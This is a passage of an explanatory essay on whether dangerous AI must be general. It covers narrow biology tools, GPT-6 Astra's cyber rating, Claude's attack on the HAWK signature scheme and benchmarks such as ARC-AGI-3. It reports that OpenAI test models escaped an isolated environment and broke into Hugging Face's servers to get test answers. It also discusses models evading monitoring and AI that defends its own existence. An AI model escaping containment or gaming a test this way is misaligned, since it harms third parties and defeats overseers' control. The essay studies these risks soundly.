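| General system | OpenAI models that broke into another company's servers; Anthropic's Claude finding flaws in cryptography | A general threat, which nobody has yet observed |

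### Narrow tools in chemistry and biology

In 2022, researchers took a model that normally designs drugs and redirected it towards toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but not whether the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted.

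Both the system and the harm are narrow here. The model works only with the structure of molecules, and its output is a list. People would have to do all the remaining work to hurt anyone, so the model is a specialist like the one in the six-stage example.

Biology has many more tools of this kind. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe them in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* as "narrow but highly capable" AI tools trained on biological data. Their organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, worked with the research institute RAND to rate 57 of the most advanced tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case assessment. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

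These ratings cover a single point in time, and RAND wants to add continuous monitoring because assessments so far have been mostly static. A spring 2026 survey, listed on the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools*, found "steady, incremental progress" across the tools since the previous winter's edition.

Narrow tools and general models seem to add to the danger in different ways. At a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several experts stressed that language models give more people access to biological knowledge and problem-solving, while others stressed that specialised tools may let sophisticated groups do more than they otherwise could. Harvard's Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate misuse risk and AI-assisted pathogen design as the one with the worst long-term consequences.

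Pathogen design is probably the best candidate for a large-scale danger from narrow AI, because a pandemic spreads without further help. The tool could have finished its work months before the first infection, so its lack of other skills would not limit the death toll. But the tool would not be a general threat. If a laboratory refused to make the pathogen, the people using the tool would have to find another laboratory or switch to a cyberattack themselves, because the tool could do neither.

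### Harm that builds up indirectly

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without directly causing it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, look for ways this could happen without AGI. They treat AI as a risk factor in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, which includes anything that leaves people less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments towards weapons that would.

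Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus on AI's effects on power and on information security. Competition over AI could lead states to cooperate less, neglect safety and build autonomous weapons. Face and voice recognition give governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Large technology companies can pressure governments. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

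Narrow AI matters to only some of these examples. Face recognisers and algorithms that rank posts are clearly narrow. But an arms race is a relationship between states, which may be competing over general AI. In the Australian dispute, the companies' leverage came from the number of people who depended on them, and they could have used it without AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a hypothesis and set aside most of AI's benefits. They make a reasonable case that there are routes from narrow AI to existential risk, but they don't try to show that narrow AI raises the total risk.

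*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more systematic account of how small harms might add up. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes an existential catastrophe. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, less severe disruptions, such as disinformation, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers, gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust. Society then becomes so fragile that a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, and this could be an event that a healthy society would have absorbed.

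Kasirzadeh mostly discusses AGI and superintelligence, but adds in a footnote that the core argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains. The ordinary harms on the list do not require even such capabilities, and many could come from software that does a single job badly or is misused by people for whom it works well.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, society could face an existential risk from AI even if no single system is a general threat. Shutting down any one system would not end the danger, because the others would continue to do damage. In that respect the danger resembles a general threat, but it does not require any system to find another route when defenders block one. The hypothesis is difficult to test. Kasirzadeh leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to other work, and without them it is hard to distinguish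 a society heading for collapse from one with serious but ordinary problems.

### General models with one dangerous skill

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. No earlier model had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

1. The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
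2. Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on that version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. At launch, OpenAI restricted the most advanced of these abilities to a small group of testers.

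Astra earned the rating for its danger in one domain, hacking, but its abilities are broader. The same launch page reports near-perfect scores in research-level mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, a test of handling unfamiliar environments, as well as record results in operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rates Astra "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, though OpenAI describes this rating as precautionary. Astra is below the High level in AI self-improvement. Its serious ratings in two domains place it between the left and right columns of the table.

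The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, happened in July 2026 and did not involve Astra. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could attack software (OpenAI, 2026). It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and placed them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

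Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and paused some of its training for two weeks. It also found that the models had got into four accounts on other services.

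OpenAI describes the models as pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". The harm was in one domain and was small compared with severe harm. But the models were general, and they needed general knowledge for at least one step, working out which organisation was likely to have the answers. They also adapted as a general threat would, finding another route when isolation blocked the obvious one, though they did so only by hacking.

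Anthropic's models have shown a related skill in mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that data comes from its claimed source. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researcher Léo Ducas designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect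 real data.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. But both are speeding up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away and is now planned for the first half of 2027. They have not published their methods or named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage an attacker could do. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets.

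Little of this work required sight, and none required a body. Program code, passwords and equations reach a model as text. Images may have played a minor part in the break-in, because OpenAI lists screenshot services among the web tools the models used. Their role is clearer in the biology tests, where one set of 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology includes some with pictures. Astra scored 56% on that set, against an average of 22% for human virologists. The model only gives advice, though, and someone else does the laboratory work.

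### Dangerous AI that falls short of AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, list several types of "strategically relevant" AI and observe that some of them could arrive before AGI or after it. Three are especially relevant here:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.
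- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.

The same list includes recursive AI, which could do all of AI research and development without people and so produce much more advanced systems. Hendrycks and colleagues define these types but don't argue at length that each could come before AGI. Still, this follows fairly naturally from their demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten kinds of ability, including hearing and the long-term storage of new memories. A system that couldn't follow a tune or remember last week's conversation would not meet that definition, but it could still be very good at attacking a power grid.

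Cyberwarfare AI may be close. Its definition resembles the second of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level. However, a model needs to meet only one of them, and OpenAI's summary of why Astra qualifies uses the language of the first, so the Critical rating doesn't establish that Astra meets the second. Finding flaws in many systems is a large part of a campaign against a power grid, but an attacker would also have to sustain the operation against people trying to stop it.

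Pandemic AI is further from what a model can do by itself, because the definition requires it to produce the pathogen as well as design it. In September 2026, Astra did not reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to equipment, complete the work without human intervention.

Self-sustaining AI is the closest of the three to a general threat and the hardest to imagine as a narrow system. A computer worm spreads by itself, takes over machines and sometimes resists removal, but it usually depends on a few fixed techniques. To survive indefinitely against determined opponents, a system would have to find new sources of money or computing power as people cut off the old ones.

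If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a system can be very dangerous without being AGI. It might still need to be general, since a system can fall well short of AGI and have an enormous range of skills. Their examples do not show that a truly narrow system could become any of the three types.

### Why OpenAI sets its safety thresholds by domain

The Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for generality. It tracks three areas separately: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta:

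1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. It would be new, in the sense that people could not bring it about in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
5. It would be immediate, or impossible to remedy in practice.

Generality does badly on the first two criteria. Knowing that a model can do many things doesn't tell us how it could kill anyone, whereas knowing that it can break into well-protected systems without help comes close. A measure of generality can also rise because of harmless improvements. In the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, for example, hearing has the same weight as reasoning, so a model could gain points by getting better at music.

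The appropriate safeguards also vary by domain. At the High level in biology, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model and misuse by customers. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when the company uses it widely internally. A model good at hacking could attack the company's systems, whereas a model good at biology would normally need someone to carry out its advice. With a single threshold for generality, engineers would know that a model might be dangerous but not what they should protect.

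However, a company can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of, and some of those cut across subjects. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of capabilities that it studies but does not yet track formally. These include a model's ability to work for a long time without direction, to survive and copy itself, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI warns that a model with both strong cyber skills and such independence might get past the company's monitoring and compromise its ability to deal with all the other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new laws, also has headings for "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control", neither of which belongs to a single subject.

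OpenAI applies domain thresholds to its own frontier models, which are already general. The thresholds help the company decide which of a model's skills require safeguards, and when, so they are not evidence that generality is irrelevant to danger.

### Do these cases depend on people or on broad models?

Someone who thinks a general threat requires generality can accept every case so far and reply that each depends on a broad range of skills. People supply the skills the model lacks in the chemistry and biology cases, while the model itself is broad in the cyber and cryptography cases.

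The point about people is convincing for the narrow tools, because none of them can choose a target, obtain materials or respond to a setback. Even a general model may not make up for these limits. The Belfer Center traces the biological risk to a combination of advanced models, biological data and manufacturing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining general agents with biological tools may create capabilities that evaluators would not see when testing either alone. Rating the tools one by one, as RAND did, could miss such capabilities.

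Human help mattered much less in the cryptography research. The person who worked with Claude on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Anthropic describes this person's contribution as project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, Claude at first would not engage with the problem because it considered progress impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. The researcher contributed persistence and a choice of target, which a malicious user could also provide without knowing any cryptography.

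In the Hugging Face case, people set the task and removed some of the safeguards, but nobody asked for the break-in. The models' human operators were trying to contain them, so it is hard to say that the operators supplied the missing skill. The incident also shows that a model can take a dangerous action without a dangerous user. OpenAI now plans for dangerous actions both with and without such a user.

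Every cyber and cryptography case from 2026 involved a broad model, but that doesn't establish that the breadth was necessary. To attack HAWK, Claude reviewed the research literature, reasoned about mathematics, wrote programs and exchanged messages with other copies of itself. This work was varied but all technical, and a model trained only on mathematics, code and scientific papers might have managed it. However, training on other subjects may improve technical skills, in which case the narrower model would be weaker. Without a specialised model of similar size and quality for comparison, we can't tell from these cases whether generality is necessary or is simply how companies happen to build capable models.

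The reply therefore defeats the argument that these cases prove a narrow AI can be a general threat by itself. It doesn't justify ignoring narrow tools, because there are people who would supply the missing skills. It also doesn't support the claim that an AI must handle more than text to be a threat, because the breadth that mattered in the cyber and cryptography cases was mostly breadth of knowledge and reasoning.

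A discovery can also remain dangerous without the system that made it. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate for a US cryptographic standard, which researchers completely broke in an hour on a laptop. Once someone knows how to break a scheme, an ordinary program can carry out the attack without general intelligence, and perhaps without AI. Switching off the model that found a weakness would not help if the method had already leaked, which is one reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their findings while the rest of the internet moves to new standards.

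## How general are current models?

The models that broke into Hugging Face and found the attack on HAWK were general in the loose sense that they could do many different things. It is harder to say how general they were, because some researchers count a system's skills and others measure how fast it learns.

### Ways to measure generality

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

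Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

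Because K is in the exponent, simple environments count most. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight. A chess engine collects reward in chess and little anywhere else, so its total is tiny however well it plays. Built-in skills and fast learning both raise the total, and the formula doesn't separate them. Modality makes no difference, since an observation is a string of symbols whether it came from a camera or a keyboard.

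Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. Υ also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective. The formula is still useful as a statement of what "general" could mean, and its weights are a way around an impossibility result discussed below.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measures that add up skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet points out that a developer can buy skill at almost any task, by writing rules by hand or by supplying enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Stripped of its technical detail, his measure takes the tasks a system has learned to do well and averages this ratio over them:

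difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A task is harder to generalise to the further it departs from what the system has already seen. If two systems learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His full definition also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, so in practice people have to approximate it with tests.

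*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper classed AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI". To count as general, a system has to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it does not need a body. Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately because they thought risk depends on both capability and autonomy. They did not specify which tasks should count, so two evaluators could put the same model on different levels.

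Google DeepMind has since started on the missing list. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) names ten abilities: perception, generation (of text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls in the human range.

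The company also said that the gap in available tests was largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The arguments about danger depend on several of these, such as learning and social cognition, so as of March 2026 evaluators had some of their poorest tests for the abilities that matter most to a general threat.

### An AGI score of 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition of AGI with a numerical scoring scheme based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A model can score up to ten points on each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

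| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are uneven. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It earned four points for retrieval, all for fluency and none for accuracy, because both models often made things up. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the high scores to plentiful training data in those subjects.

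Vision and hearing account for ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 on the AGI score. Working memory for images and for combinations of media accounts for two more. The scoring scheme makes perception part of generality by definition. Vision and hearing are worth 20 points and the non-text parts of working memory another 8, so a text-only system could score at most 72, even if it matched an educated adult at everything else. The European Commission, by contrast, accepts language alone as enough for a general-purpose model. Using the AGI score to argue that a threat must be multimodal would therefore assume part of the conclusion.

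Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and the choice makes quite a difference to the total. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would fall to 44%. If storage didn't count at all, it would rise to 63%. Adding the points also doesn't fit well with the paper's comparison of a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest part. A specialist's weak stages ruined the six-stage plan, but in this scheme a system that scores zero on one ability loses only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile as well as the total.

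People also grade the models by hand. The scheme describes tasks and gives examples, and a grader uses the best tests available at the time to decide whether the model can do them. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the questions. But graders can reasonably disagree, and the marks are coarse, so one judgement about one skill can move the total by several points. GPT-5, for example, got two of the four points for induction (working out a rule from examples).

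Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is not the score of a current model. Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. It lost two for induction and one for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback), and models have since improved a great deal at both, as the ARC-AGI results below show. Yet a model with full marks on those two and otherwise the same as GPT-5 would score just 60%, even though the change matters a lot for how a system copes with the unexpected.

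### Do abilities rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor. They find it with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many test scores. Researchers have applied the same method to language models.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects something like intelligence or just accumulated learning. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study, along with one by Ren and colleagues from the same year, as evidence that many capabilities closely follow the computing power used in the first and largest phase of training. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*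 (2023), an earlier analysis led by Burnell, covered 29 models and 27 tasks and instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

It may seem that a strong general factor rules out a jagged profile. It doesn't, because the two describe different comparisons. A simple factor model is:

score of model m on test t = aₜ + bₜ × gₘ + error

Here gₘ is the model's general ability, bₜ is how steeply scores on the test rise with that ability, and aₜ is the test's starting level. Correlations between tests depend on bₜ and the size of the errors, but not on aₜ, so a test can be very hard for every model without weakening the factor.

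Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 on a visual task. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation. But the newest model is excellent at mathematics and poor at the visual task, and the gap between the two scores has grown from 40 points to 70.

The research group Epoch AI builds the common factor into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch predicts each score as

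σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare models that never took the same test. This is handy for following progress over time, but an index that gives each model one number assumes a single dimension and can't be evidence for it. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham looked at what was left after taking out the main factor. The next-largest pattern was being good at agentic tasks while being weaker at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models had the most of it.

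The general factor could simply reflect training budgets. A developer that spends ten times as much on training usually buys more data on every subject, so scores would rise together even if practice in one subject did nothing for another. The studies also include only language models, and adding narrow systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold would weaken the factor. The correlations therefore give a safety team a good reason to test for hacking skill when a language model's mathematics improves, but they are no evidence that a dangerous skill has to come with many others.

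### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning in his sense. Each one has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original 2019 version. The best program in the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. A harder version followed in March 2025, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24% on it.

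Frontier models' scores then rose quickly on both versions, perhaps because of training on similar puzzles rather than greater general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can generate millions of such puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions, leaving it much less to learn during the test. As evidence, the foundation quotes the private reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC-AGI's number code for colours even though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code.

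ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols and draw only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Only 25 of the games are public. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

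Scoring depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The ratio is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the score.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is far better than an average person achieves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, with around ten people trying most games. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the public set, all ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another. Players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. The human baseline for each level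 is the median among the players who completed it, so a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two months later the newest models were doing no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts to find out why. The models often identified what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout or other games from their training data. They also won some levels by luck and carried the wrong theory forward. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It did not recover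 from this mistake on the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes.

By November the best models had closed the gap. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. The provider's harness also lets it keep its private reasoning.

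| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both figures for GPT-6.2 and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard harness, at 81.2%. On ARC Prize's *Results* leaderboard, Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 99.1%, so the breakthrough is not limited to one company.

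GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the provider's harness. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of symbolic rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. This ability is close to the skill that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 lacked in May.

### Which harness gives the right score?

OpenAI first drew attention to the gap between the two columns by complaining about the standard harness. In July its researchers found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

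According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings any customer can use are fair, but software made for the benchmark isn't. He had good reason for this distinction. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got older Claude models to score 99% on the public games by having them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. But success with a custom harness may not carry over. In the foundation's own trials, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

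Press coverage sometimes confused the two columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted jump, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra, compared scores from different harnesses. TNW itself had printed that comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

The provider's harness is the better guide to danger, since people would be facing a model with its memory switched on. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, and it also shows how much of this ability depends on a model remembering its earlier reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

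### What the games leave untested

ARC Prize concludes that Astra is a major advance towards generalisation but is not AGI. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have a tight format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complicated and open-ended. It plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

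The games leave out much of what a general threat would have to do. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player never faces bad luck. Nothing moves until the player does. Every game has a solution that people have already found, and failing a level has no consequences outside the game. Above all, nobody is trying to stop the player. A game with guards tests planning around obstacles, but the guards follow rules, whereas a company's security staff might study an intruder and change their methods overnight.

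The games also don't test vision in the ordinary sense. People see a coloured picture, but a model receives each frame as text, one number per cell, so a text-only model could take the test. The foundation found that reading the frames was not what held models back. A perfect score shows that a model can work out unfamiliar spatial rules from symbols, but not whether it can interpret a photograph.

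Counting actions is also not quite the same as measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, which divides by prior knowledge and all relevant experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience gained inside the game, so a model's score isn't reduced for the huge amount of text it trained on or for long thinking between moves. Action counts also leave out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

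A model that does well on one kind of novel problem may do poorly on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4% and 2.6%. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness used for each score. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

A small model built for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can do fairly well on them. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. The previous year's winner scored 24%, though on a different set of puzzles. A model this specialized presumably can't draft a contract or fix a server, so success on ARC-AGI-2 is evidence of generality only in a system that wasn't built for those puzzles.

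On ARC-AGI-3, competitors had to run their programs without internet access and on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a compressed open model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. The entry kept a file of confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable programs for each game, and its weights were never trained on the test games. Frieder attributes much of the result to the engineering around the model. Still, the model's weights are open and the winning entries are public, so fast learning may not stay inside a few companies' data centres.

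### Is any intelligence general?

A more basic objection is that these tests measure something that doesn't exist. Mueller attacked the idea of limitless generality in machines, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that even people have general intelligence.

The mathematical background is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers to some questions and must guess the answers to three more. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. If all eight are equally likely, any method of guessing will get 1.5 answers right on average. More generally, the theorem shows that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when averaged over every conceivable problem with equal weight, so a method can do better than average on some problems only by doing worse on others.

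The theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight. Most conceivable problems have no pattern at all, and nobody encounters them. In the world people live in, objects persist, causes precede effects and rules stay the same from day to day, so a learner that expects such regularities will beat one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the theorem because it gives simple environments far more weight than patternless ones. The theorem still rules out a learner that is best at everything.

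In December 2025 LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with one another, and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't grasp. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and the models behind modern AI have architectures that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

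LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but that being able to learn something in principle is of little use if it takes forever. To support this, he modelled the optic nerve as a million fibres that are each on or off. A yes-or-no visual task is then a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it can carry out at most that many functions, which is a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

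The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those functions are random lists of answers, and no physical system could store more than a tiny share of them. If "general" means covering them all, nothing is general, and the word can't be used to distinguish a person from a chess engine. In the ordinary comparative sense, Hassabis is right that humans are very general, and GPT-6 Astra is much more general than Stockfish.

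LeCun does have a point about the standard, because nearly every measure here compares systems with people. Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from human psychology, and ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that people can solve using ideas that come naturally to them. A system could be broad in ways that such tests don't measure, for example by spotting patterns across millions of network logs that no person could hold in mind. An evaluator who looked only at human abilities might underrate it.

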